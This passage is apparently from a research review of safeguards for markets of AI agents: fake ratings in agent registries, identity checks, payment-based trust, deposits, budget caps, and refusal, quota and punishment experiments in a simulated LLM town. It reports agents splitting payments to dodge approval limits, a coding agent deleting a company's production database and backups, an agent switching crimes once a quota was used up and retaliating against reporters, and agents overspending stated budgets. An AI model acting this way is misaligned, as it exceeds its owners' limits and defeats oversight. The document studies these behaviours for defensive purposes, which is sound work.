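The rate of buying from honest sellers ranged from 17% to 33%, which Karten and colleagues take as a sign that the buyer was cautious but still took part in the market. The one-car limit keeps the rates for both honest and false sellers low, because a buyer that sees five listings has to leave at least four. The ratio between the two rates is more informative. If they have the same denominator, the trained buyer was 1.5 to 3 times as likely to buy from an honest seller as from a false one. This is a modest ability to tell them apart, and much of the buyer's safety came from buying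 little.

One cautious buyer among twelve does honest sellers little harm, and in training the other eleven ran on the untrained model. If every buyer turned down most honest offers, a new seller would struggle to collect the votes it needs to prove itself. An identity check that reduced the number of false sellers would then help honest sellers more than it helped buyers.

### Fake accounts on live systems

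Real registries of AI agents already show the same weaknesses. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on public blockchains and recording feedback about them, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or leave a rating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May. It found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each chain had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Registrations have grown quickly since. *AgentValve*, discussed below, puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

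The registry's only defence against fake ratings is that owners cannot rate their own agents. An owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new wallet (a blockchain account) and rating the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source. On Base, the chain with the most feedback, this flagged 90.6% of reviewers and 92.6% of feedback. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

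A shared funder does not prove fakery, because a platform that sets up wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern. Some groups are very hard to explain that way, though. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain.

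The flagged feedback inflated scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings, but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the motive is not always to raise scores. Much of the activity looks like automated filler.

Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry never verifies it. On Base, 770 ratings included such claimed proof, and the researchers flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. A rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, and one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90. That rating cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent with traceable income on Base had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

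Moltbook, a social platform for agents, had 88 registered agents for each human owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz, which sells security services and so benefits from finding such holes, also reported that a simple loop could register millions of agents and that people could post as "AI agents". The ratio alone does not show abuse, since one owner may have good reasons to run many agents, but it does make the number of accounts on Moltbook a poor guide to the number of independent parties behind them.

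### Verified legal identity

The most direct remedy is to tie every account to a person or company that a court could hold liable. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for doing this. An approved institution first verifies the owner and issues a signed credential. The owner then registers on a blockchain with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid without revealing its contents. Every agent the owner registers is linked to that record. A biometric check ensures that only the owner can operate the agent, and the agent proves to each trading partner that it is running the registered program.

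An agent's registered identity is a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, which partly settles when a modified agent counts as a new one. Even a slightly changed version would no longer match the fingerprint and would need a new registration. That registration would lead to the same owner, so a sanction on the owner would still apply.

To return after a ban, a dishonest seller would need to buy, borrow or steal someone else's verified identity. There is no tested figure for what this would cost in an agent market. The cost would depend on how carefully institutions verify identities and how many people would lend their names for a fee. Identity checks also need institutions and rules that many platforms would accept, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in today's infrastructure.

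### Trust limited by past payments

Other designs leave accounts anonymous and free, but give them influence only through money they have spent. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ranks sellers separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers that the buyer already pays. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4, and another customer has paid the same service $8 and a data seller $3. The data seller is then connected to the buyer through the other customer and the translation service. In the simplest version, its score is the smallest payment on that route, $3.

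An attacker could create 1,000 accounts that each pay $1,000 to the attacker's data shop, but the shop's score would still be zero because nothing connects those accounts to the buyer. To raise the score, the accounts would first have to pay the translation service, which the buyer already uses, and the attacker would lose that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the shop's score cannot exceed the total that the fake accounts have paid to sellers the buyer already uses, however many accounts there are.

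They tested Anduin on records of x402, a system for small automatic payments between programs, where the median payment was one cent. For 813 buyers, they calculated the minimum cost of putting a fake seller at the top of every buyer's list. With the best version of Anduin, it was $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent in 90 days. With the standard method, which counts how many of a buyer's fellow customers have paid each seller, it was $358. With a ranking based on how much fellow customers had spent, it was two cents. Anduin was almost as accurate as the standard method, ranking the seller a buyer chose next in first place for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2%.

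The protection is much weaker if the attacker picks its target. Reaching the top of the list for the largest buyer cost $291, about two days of that buyer's average spending. The proof also assumes the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays. An attacker that first won customers with one honest service could send its fake payments through that service and lose only the fees.

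The researchers worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle gains if agents trade more in USDC, and a method that needs only payment records suits it well. The calculations use public payment data, so others can check them.

*AgentValve*, by Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), limits how much a buyer can lose instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The system reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the purchase. A bad report destroys the reserved trust, while a good one releases it and adds direct trust between the buyer and seller.

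If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a group of fake accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment, whether it has four accounts or 10,000. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, exposure stayed at the limit, while under rules that counted positive feedback it grew 10,000-fold. These results mostly confirm the arithmetic, because Zhang and colleagues set up the competing rules so that each new identity added the same amount of exposure.

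The limit does not cap total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the trust is released and the seller can cheat again. The paper also doesn't establish a minimum cost for an attack, since a refund can return the attacker's money without removing the trust it bought. Attackers can also pose as buyers and destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good service. In the worst case tested, each dollar they had paid destroyed $15 of trust.

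One of the three authors works at Google, and another is affiliated with Mysten Labs, the company behind the Sui blockchain. The design needs a blockchain to process every payment, so Mysten has a business interest in it. At Ethereum prices, approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, so the method suits larger purchases on Ethereum.

### Deposits

A deposit can be taken as a penalty even if nobody knows who owns the account. A seller with nine false accounts must make nine deposits, and changing names does not recover a forfeited one. Xiong and colleagues recommend that reviewers also put up a stake, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed their rating. They also recommend limiting each owner's influence, so that splitting a stake among many wallets gains nothing.

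The size of the deposit is the main difficulty. In the Lemon Market, a poor car sold as mint brings in about $41,000 more than it is worth. A deposit that the seller forfeits at the first proven fraud would have to exceed $41,000 if buyers prove every fraud, and $82,000 if they prove half. An honest newcomer selling one fair car for $20,000 would have to deposit at least twice that amount.

Neither Anduin nor *AgentValve* tests a refundable deposit. The closest mechanism is *AgentValve*'s nonrefundable entry fee. A new seller can pay, say, $50 and receive $50 of initial trust. A fraud that used up only this initial trust would at best break even. But a seller that behaves well at first can earn more trust without paying another fee, so patient cheats can still profit.

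### What honest traders give up

All of these remedies also impose costs on traders who have done nothing wrong.

| Basis of trust | What another account requires | What honest traders reveal | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified legal identity | Another person's verified identity | Their identity, to the institution that checks it; which agents share an owner, to everyone | People without accepted documents; people who need to stay anonymous |
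| Past payments | Real purchases from sellers that the victims already use | Whom they pay and how much | New buyers and new sellers |
| Deposit | Another deposit | Little beyond the sum held | Honest traders without spare money |

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the loss of privacy from legal identity checks but cannot eliminate it. An anonymous owner can be fined only if somebody can uncover their name, and whoever has that power can misuse it or lose the data.

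Payment-based trust excludes some traders. Anduin cannot rate sellers for a buyer who has no past purchases, and a new seller stays unrated until a connected customer pays it. Even established buyers in the test got ratings for an average of 381 sellers, about a tenth of those with at least two customers. In a trust network that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 sampled payments could not go through by any route because the network had too little trust between the two sides. Nearly all payments went through on denser artificial networks, so the problem may shrink as a market grows. It would be worst at the start, when most traders are new.

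### A verified agent can still cheat

Ramji and colleagues point out that credentials certify who somebody is but not the quality of their service. Proof that an agent is running its registered program has the same limitation, since the program may have been written to cheat. In *Institutional AI*, the regulator knew both firms' identities throughout, but without fines the firms still divided the products between them.

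An identity check also achieves little on a platform that rarely detects fraud or never punishes it. The platform needs signed records of actions to show which account did what, and the owner must have something to lose. A fine deters a verified owner little more than an anonymous one if the verified owner has no money or is in a country whose courts will not enforce it. A ban that follows the owner from account to account would still deter such owners if they want to keep trading.

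Stolen credentials weaken identity checks. Fortune (2026) reported that a security hole at Moltbook let a Wiz researcher pose as any agent on the platform. Even if Moltbook had verified every owner, an intruder could have cheated under an owner's name, and the penalty would have fallen on that owner.

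## Budget caps on what agents may spend

An identity check does little against a verified agent that has a bug, follows a careless instruction or is controlled by an intruder. A budget cap limits the damage in all these cases, regardless of who ordered the payment or why. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A cap of $100 a day would have limited it to $1,100.

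### What an operator can cap

| Cap on | Can the operator check it before the agent acts? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if the price is fixed | Cheap actions that do great harm |
| Computing | Only roughly, because the length of a model's answer is unknown until it ends | One long answer can overshoot the limit |
| Number of actions | Yes | The size of each action |
| Total loss | No, it reacts to losses that have already occurred | A sudden loss larger than the limit |

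Even a money cap takes care to enforce. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines a limit per transaction with daily, weekly and monthly limits, and reserves the money as soon as it approves a payment. Without the reservation, two requests for $80 that arrived together could both pass a check against the same remaining $100. Caps on actions can be very specific, such as the quota on crimes that the experimenters set in the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents*.

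A cap guarantees a limit on the harm an agent has to pay for out of its budget, but not on harm that costs almost nothing to cause. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, says a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, and no plausible spending cap would have blocked the request.

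*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six separate ceilings for this problem, including one on irreversible effects and one on computing costs. A ceiling of zero irreversible effects would have stopped the deletion only if someone had already classified the request as irreversible. This ceiling therefore requires the operator to judge actions in advance, which a plain spending cap does not.

### Enforcing a cap and announcing it

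An operator who sets a cap also has to decide whether to tell the agent about it. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated these two decisions in an experiment on coding agents. Each agent received a short Python program with a bug, submitted a corrected version and learned only how many hidden tests that version passed. It could make up to ten attempts.

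The main test used 136 programs and one open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, with four runs per program under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), enough for about two attempts. A controller outside the model blocked any call that might exceed the cap. In the placebo condition, the experimenters enforced the cap without mentioning it and added an unrelated sentence as long as the budget announcement.

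| Condition | Cap enforced | Added sentence | Programs repaired | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated only | No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced cap | Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the agents lowered the repair rate by 20 percentage points. Announcing the cap raised the rate by 4.4 points over the silent cap, but this need not mean that agents planned their spending, because an unrelated sentence describing the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with this placebo, announcing the budget lowered the rate by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens the difference was −4.2 points, and a running countdown did no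 better than a neutral message at each turn. Nabi and colleagues tested only one unrelated sentence, so they cannot rule out that mentioning an evaluation changed the agents' behaviour.

The cap cut the number of tokens used per repair roughly twelvefold, mostly by ending runs that would not have succeeded. Of the 544 baseline runs, 136 repaired nothing and continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. At close to 40,000 tokens each, those runs would account for nearly all of the 5.5 million tokens used in the baseline. A looser cap would probably have kept most of the reduction and lost fewer repairs. On a second set of 18 programs, the repair rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

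The cap also wasted the tokens spent on runs it cut off before a repair. Under the silent cap, all 253 failed runs had run out of budget. Since 144 runs failed in the baseline, roughly 109 of the 253 would have ended in a repair if the agent could have continued. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) calls usage limits a naive fix for this reason and reports complaints from users who lost much of their allowance to unfinished answers.

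Pausing an agent when it reaches its budget cap wastes less than terminating it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap on Anthropic's agent platform that pauses a session at the limit so that the owner can raise the cap. This helps only if somebody is available to decide, and the cap effectively doesn't limit spending if the owner always raises it.

The experiment tested agents individually rather than in an economy. Each worked on a fixed problem, with nobody to trade with and nothing to gain from evading the cap. In a market, a cap on buyers would also reduce what sellers earn, and tokens that one agent could not use might be worth more to another. The models were also small. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory countdown that the company offers for its much stronger models, which may make better use of the information.

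### Whether agents adapt to a stated budget

Larger models have not done much better when an experimenter states a budget and leaves them to manage it. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 304 tasks and a price list on which a keyword search cost 18 units and a deep research tool cost 260. Agents needed the research tool for 115 of the tasks, where the intended route to the answer cost about 322 units.

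GPT-5.4 never used the tool on those tasks with a budget of 202, which was too small to cover the route. It used the tool once with a budget of 370 and three times with 644. At each budget, it used no tools at all in at least 64% of runs, so it may not have recognised that it needed more evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, using the research tool on 1.4% of them with a budget of 90 and on 19.4% with a budget of 480.

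The stated budget did not reliably limit spending either. With a budget of 90 units, Gemini spent 116 on average and Anthropic's Sonnet spent 122, which is a further reason to enforce a cap outside the agent.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest having the agent estimate how much each part of a project would improve with more money, then having an ordinary optimisation program split the budget. In a comparison they report, this method, which Talgam-Cohen helped develop, preserved more of the quality of a run with no budget limit than letting a language model split the budget did. The advantage was largest when the budget was tightest.

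### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent that can hire other agents can also get round its own limit, unless the limit covers everything they spend. Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets an agent hands out never add up to more than its own. For a parent with budget B and sub-agents with budgets b₁ to bₙ, the conservation rule is

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Suppose an owner gives a coordinating agent 100,000 tokens. The coordinator keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives 40,000 to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer. The researcher keeps 10,000 of its share and hires two searchers with 15,000 each. If it tries to hire a third on the same terms, the system refuses, because its commitments would total 55,000 and exceed its 40,000 budget. If the analyst finishes after using 18,000 tokens, the remaining 12,000 go back to the coordinator's reserve, raising it to 22,000.

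Without the rule, each agent might pass on its whole limit. If the coordinator's three workers each received 100,000 tokens and each hired three more agents with the same limit, the nine agents at the bottom could spend 900,000. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, leaves this gap open on purpose. It lets one agent authorise another to spend, say, 50 cents, but does not track total spending. Ten such authorisations could cost $5, so the software that runs the agents has to track the total.

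Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two inexpensive models from 2025. In one experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it, on 70 programming problems. Agents with a contract had a cap of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on their remaining budget, while agents without one had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

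The token cap cannot have produced that saving. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, none of the 70 runs under contract can have used even 30,000 tokens, so the cap of 50,000 never stopped a run. The saving must have come from other parts of the contract, most likely the limit on rounds, because a few very long runs seem to account for much of the uncapped total. To confirm this, the experiment would need a condition with the same limits but no budget messages.

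Another experiment tested the conservation rule. A researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked through 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. The rule was never broken, as expected, because the system checks it whenever it allocates a budget. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it, because the system can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. An overshoot of 16,000 tokens would exceed the coordinator's original reserve in the example above.

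The other two experiments measured how tighter limits affected quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. In 24 exercises in crisis communication, a quality target and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23% without a measurable loss of quality.

### One cap and many accounts

The conservation rule covers only agents the system knows are related. If a platform caps each account at C, a party with K accounts can spend K × C. The same problem can arise by accident. In Docker's agent software, sub-agents share their session's budget, but each new session gets a new budget.

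Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how large K can be. The company accused three AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models so they could train their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so the average account would have stayed under a limit of 1,000.

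Tight per-account caps restrict honest heavy users first. To hold 24,000 accounts to a total of one million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 42. An honest customer whose agent needs 500 exchanges would hit that limit almost immediately, while the attacker could open more accounts. A cap on each verified owner avoids this problem if the identity checks work. Zhang and colleagues' trust limit is another way to make many accounts share one cap.

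An agent can also get around a cap within one account by splitting a purchase into smaller payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, notes that payments can each follow the rules but together exceed what the owner intended. If an owner requires approval for purchases above $100, an agent can avoid it by buying a $900 service in ten instalments of $90. Caps on daily and monthly totals close this gap.

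### Caps across a whole market

No published study appears to have randomised spending caps across a whole simulated economy, so budget caps have the least comparative evidence of the methods compared here. The closest study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), capped the positions and losses of up to 800 trading agents in a simulated stock market.

Each agent managed 300 shares and bought or sold with probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured in three language models. The caps kept an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Wang and Saxena compared these caps with a circuit breaker, which automatically froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price. The table gives the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 paired runs, with 400 agents that followed the choices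 of a DeepSeek model.

| Condition | Fake bad news | Large sale | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss caps | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The caps worked about as well as the halt when falling prices triggered the agents' sales. They were less effective against fake news, because agents sold in response to the headline before they had lost anything.

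What agents did on reaching the limit mattered even more than the limit itself. When agents that reached the 3% loss sold their shares instead of ceasing to trade, 400 of 450 shocks caused the price to fall by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

The tight position cap also reduced trade in normal times. In a calm hour, agents that followed Gemini's choices traded 9.8% of their holdings without controls, but only 4.1% with the caps and the halt together. The 300-share cap equalled their starting position, so they could not buy. Raising it to 600 restored all of the lost trade and changed the depth of the price falls by at most 0.1 points. An operator who tested only the tighter cap would have overestimated how much trade must be lost to limit price falls.

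These agents followed fixed probabilities, so they could not respond to a cap by splitting orders or opening accounts. Agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had more freedom and wrote catch limits into the laws of their simulated fishery. One law restricted catches to let the population grow, although the simulation had no population growth.

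To test spending caps directly, researchers would run the same economy of LLM agents under several limits, with the same random seeds, and measure both the harm prevented and the honest trade lost. Some agents would also need to be able to open extra accounts, because a cap that appears effective when each owner has one account may do nothing when owners have many.

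## Refusal, punishment and record-keeping in a simulated town

A spending cap cannot limit harmful acts that cost an agent nothing, such as threats. Threats were the most common crime in CoordX World, a simulated town of ten LLM agents. Three researchers built the town to compare ways of enforcing the same rules on the same agents: refusing every crime, allowing a quota of each type, punishing offenders afterwards, or only keeping a signed record of what everyone did. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports four studies of the town, with 79 main runs.

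### The town and the people who built it

All ten agents run on one model, a version of xAI's Grok. Every agent takes a turn each simulated hour and can use 39 tools to move, talk, work, vote and so on. Four of the tools are crimes: punching another agent, intimidating it, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. An agent runs out of energy in six hours unless it recharges, which costs one credit, and it dies after ten hours with no energy. Agents earn credits by working. They also have an Influence score, which rises when they work or take physical action, including crimes.

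The town is a smaller copy of the one in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), where a population of Grok agents turned violent. The original software is not public, so the researchers built their copy from its published prompts and logs. Because they wanted a worst case, they adjusted the copy in pilot runs until its agents behaved similarly. The amount of crime in the town is therefore partly a design choice, and only the differences between conditions are informative.

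The researchers pre-registered each study, fixing the hypotheses, conditions, seeds and run length before the first main run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that such experiments are cheap and easy to scale. That also makes it easy to run many versions and publish the most flattering one. These researchers had a stake in the results, because two of the three designed the CoordX protocol, the record-keeping system under test, and all three designed its rule language. They report every run and the hypotheses that failed, and have published their code and data. However, most conditions had only three or five runs, so they did no significance tests.

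### How a record can refuse an action

A CoordX record is a tree of entries, one for each action. Each entry carries its author's signature, and nobody can change it afterwards. The signature proves who acted, but not whether the action was allowed. To check that, the parties attach a "type", a short document of rules in the language that Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) describe in *CoordX Types*. For example, a type for approving documents can reject any approval that does not come from the next person on a list.

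Each party's own software checks every new entry against the rules. Every check finishes because the language the rules are written in has no open-ended loops. Rules can use only the new entry and earlier ones, so any two parties with the same entries get the same result and don't have to trust each other's checks.

The first three studies used six conditions:

- **No rules:** the simulation carries out every action, and nothing happens to offenders.
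- **Signed records only:** every action becomes a signed entry, but no rules apply to it.
- **Refusal:** the type rejects every use of a crime tool before it takes effect.
- **Quotas:** the type allows each crime up to a limit, which is the Australian rate for that crime multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100.
- **Punishment on witness evidence:** a victim or witness can report a crime, and the offender is fined if the report is proven.
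- **Punishment on signed records:** the same, but the signed entry proves every report of a real crime.

In the witness condition, the software decides each report of a real crime by a random draw, without anyone weighing testimony. The draw uses the rate at which police in New South Wales resolve that type of crime: 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for punching, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson. In every condition, the prompt accurately explained to the agents how the rules worked.

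### Records, refusals and quotas

Study 1 compared no rules, signed records, refusal and the four quotas over three simulated days. A world counted as collapsed if fewer than five agents were alive at the end.

| Condition (3 runs each) | Crimes per run (range) | Refused attempts per run | Worlds that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 12.3 (0–33) | – | 2 |
| Signed records only | 8.7 (3–20) | – | 1 |
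| Refusal | 0 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Quota × 1 | 1.3 (1–2) | 12.0 | 1 |
| Quota × 10 | 7.0 (6–9) | 11.0 | 0 |
| Quota × 30 | 12.3 (0–31) | 24.7 | 1 |
| Quota × 100 | 5.3 (1–13) | 0 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that signing every action made no meaningful difference. This is plausible, since nobody used the records, but the runs varied too much to reveal a moderate effect. A single run accounted for 33 of the 37 crimes without rules, and another for 20 of the 26 crimes with signed records. Chance alone could make a large difference. The quota of 100 times the Australian rate never blocked anything, so those worlds effectively had no rule, yet they had fewer than half as many crimes as the worlds without rules.

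Refusal necessarily brought crime down to zero because the simulation never carried out a refused action. It did not make the agents attempt fewer crimes. They made 87 refused attempts in three runs, more than twice the number of crimes in the worlds without rules. One agent, Anchor, made 73 of them.

One of the three worlds with refusal still collapsed, with three agents left alive. The dead agents had run out of energy. Across the study, agents often died with unspent credits because they kept working and stopped recharging. Most of the unstable worlds with quotas also failed for reasons other than crime, so Study 1 provides little evidence about whether preventing crime keeps a society going.

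No world exceeded its quotas. But in one run with a quota of 30 times the Australian rate, agents used up the intimidation quota and then turned to punching. The researchers call intimidation the mildest of the four crimes, so limiting it separately led agents to commit a worse one. A joint quota that counted a punch as several threats would have allowed less of this switching.

The quotas may also be harder to enforce outside the simulation. In the town, a single program checked every action. If several parties kept the record instead, two agents could each use the last punch in the quota at the same moment. A rule checks each entry only against earlier ones, so it would accept both. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, a type can show that such a conflict happened but cannot prevent it. Refusing every crime avoids the problem because it requires no counting.

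### More crime under punishment

For Study 2, the researchers made it harder for agents to die by accident by automatically recharging any agent with credits when its energy reached zero. They also raised the rewards for crime. A punch or a threat earned 80 Influence and a theft up to 40 credits, and agents with more Influence earned more from work. They had chosen these amounts in pilot runs, as the lowest of three settings that produced at least ten crimes a day.

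Each condition in the table had five runs of three days.

| Condition | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment on witness evidence | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment on signed records | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal again prevented all crime, and this time no world with refusal collapsed. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, there was more crime on average under both kinds of punishment than with no rules. This doesn't show that punishment causes crime, because a difference of about 15 crimes per run could easily be chance when one run under punishment on signed records had 2 crimes and another had 123.

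The study barely tested punishment, because agents could report a crime only at the police station, as in the original town, and few victims went there. They reported 16% of crimes in the witness condition and only 4% in the signed-records condition, so records that could prove every report were of little use.

The total also combines two opposite changes. Anchor committed about 100 more crimes under either kind of punishment than without rules, while the other nine agents committed fewer, and the fewest where proof was certain. An operator who saw only the total or the population average would think that punishment had failed with everyone.

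### One agent's instructions

Anchor committed 90% of all crimes in Study 2 and 86% in Study 3. Its profile, which comes from Akkil and colleagues, gives it the role of "conflict mediator" but instructs it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The original prompt for all agents also lists punching and intimidation as ways to gain Influence, although it adds that physical violence is criminal. Anchor was therefore roughly following its instructions. In its reasoning, it treated a report against it as more of the conflict it sought, not as a drawback.

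To test whether the rewards mattered, the researchers repeated two of the conditions with the effects of Influence switched off. Crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If Anchor had been committing crimes to gain Influence, removing its benefits should have visibly reduced crime.

This makes the town a hard but narrow test of deterrence. Like the trolls in Ng and Shen's marketplace, Anchor had a goal that the penalty did not affect. The results show how an agent responds to a fine when its instructions favour the offence. They are much weaker evidence about the usual worry in a market, that many agents will each be tempted to cheat a little for profit.

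### Reporting from anywhere

In Study 3 the researchers tested punishment more fairly by letting agents report a crime from any place. They ran only the two punishment conditions, with the same five seeds, for two days instead of three. The researchers had set a spending limit on model use that stopped two runs early, so they repeated both with a higher limit.

| Five runs each | Witness evidence | Signed records |
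|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |

Agents now reported about a third of crimes in both conditions. The large difference in how many reports were upheld follows almost entirely from the design. Most crimes were intimidation, and 48.6% of valid intimidation reports were upheld under the random draw, compared with all of them under signed records. The three reports that failed in the signed-records condition matched no crime. The researchers point out that an ordinary log kept by an honest operator would have worked equally well.

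Runs with signed records had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs, a difference that was not built into the simulation. But five pairs is a small sample. Even if signed records made no difference, one condition or the other would have fewer crimes in at least four pairs about 38% of the time.

Anchor's crimes fell by 19 and the other nine agents' by 17, so Anchor accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction. The researchers' own figures therefore do not support their claim that the reduction came from the other nine agents and not from Anchor. The others did change far more in relative terms, as their crimes fell by 61% and Anchor's by 15%.

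Punishing Anchor had no visible effect on what it did next. It received 54 of the 57 fines, and the median time between a fine and the same agent's next crime was one hour. Only eight fines were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time for one.

These fines left the offender free to act. The simulation did not test a suspension like SWARM's circuit breaker, which would have stopped Anchor even if punishment did not deter it. When one agent commits nearly nine in ten crimes, suspending it after its second or third proven offence could prevent most crime without refusing any action in advance. Suspension would depend on reliable reports and a working identity check.

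### Why crime still paid

The researchers explain part of the result with a calculation in the style of Becker. A threat earned the offender 80 Influence, and a proven report cost it 210. The expected cost of a crime is

share of crimes reported × share of reports proven × 210

This was 0.33 × 1 × 210, or about 69, with signed records and 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34, with witness evidence. Both are less than 80, so even an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept committing crimes.

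The signed-records condition was close to the break-even point. Crossing it would have required agents to report just over 38% of crimes instead of 33%, or a penalty above about 242. With witness evidence the gap was much wider, since agents would have had to report 78% of crimes. In Study 2, where victims rarely reached the police station, the expected cost with signed records was only about 9.

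The researchers conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention in the town. But no condition made crime unprofitable, so their studies do not show whether deterrence works when it meets Becker's condition. Runs with a penalty of 300 would have tested this. That penalty probably would not have changed Anchor's behavior, given how little the rewards seemed to affect it. The other nine agents might have responded, but they already committed so few crimes that an effect would be hard to detect.

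### Certain proof, or being told of it

The two punishment conditions also differed in their prompts. With signed records, the prompt said that "a reported crime is always proven". With witness evidence, it said only that a reported crime may be proven. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agents responded to the proof, to that wording or to both.

The sentence seems the likelier explanation for the nine agents other than Anchor. They received only three fines in ten runs of Study 3, so almost none of them had been punished. They could have learned from seeing Anchor fined, but Anchor's fines were a weak warning because it kept offending. In Study 2, the nine agents committed half as many crimes with signed records as with witness evidence, even though fewer reports were proven with signed records. The sentence explains that pattern better than enforcement does, but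 the numbers are so small that one or two agents in a single run could have produced them.

To separate the effect of the signed records from that of the sentence, the researchers could keep the records and use the weaker sentence. The opposite combination would make the prompt untrue, because agents would read that proof is certain when it is not. If the sentence causes most of the effect, announcing strict enforcement would be an easy way to influence agents, at least until they noticed that nothing happened to offenders.

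### What happened to the agents who reported

A system that relies on reports can put the agents who make them at risk. In Study 2, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them in the witness condition and 33 in the signed-records condition, though 25 of the 33 occurred in a single run. In Study 3, the figures were 15 and 17. The researchers describe these crimes as retribution.

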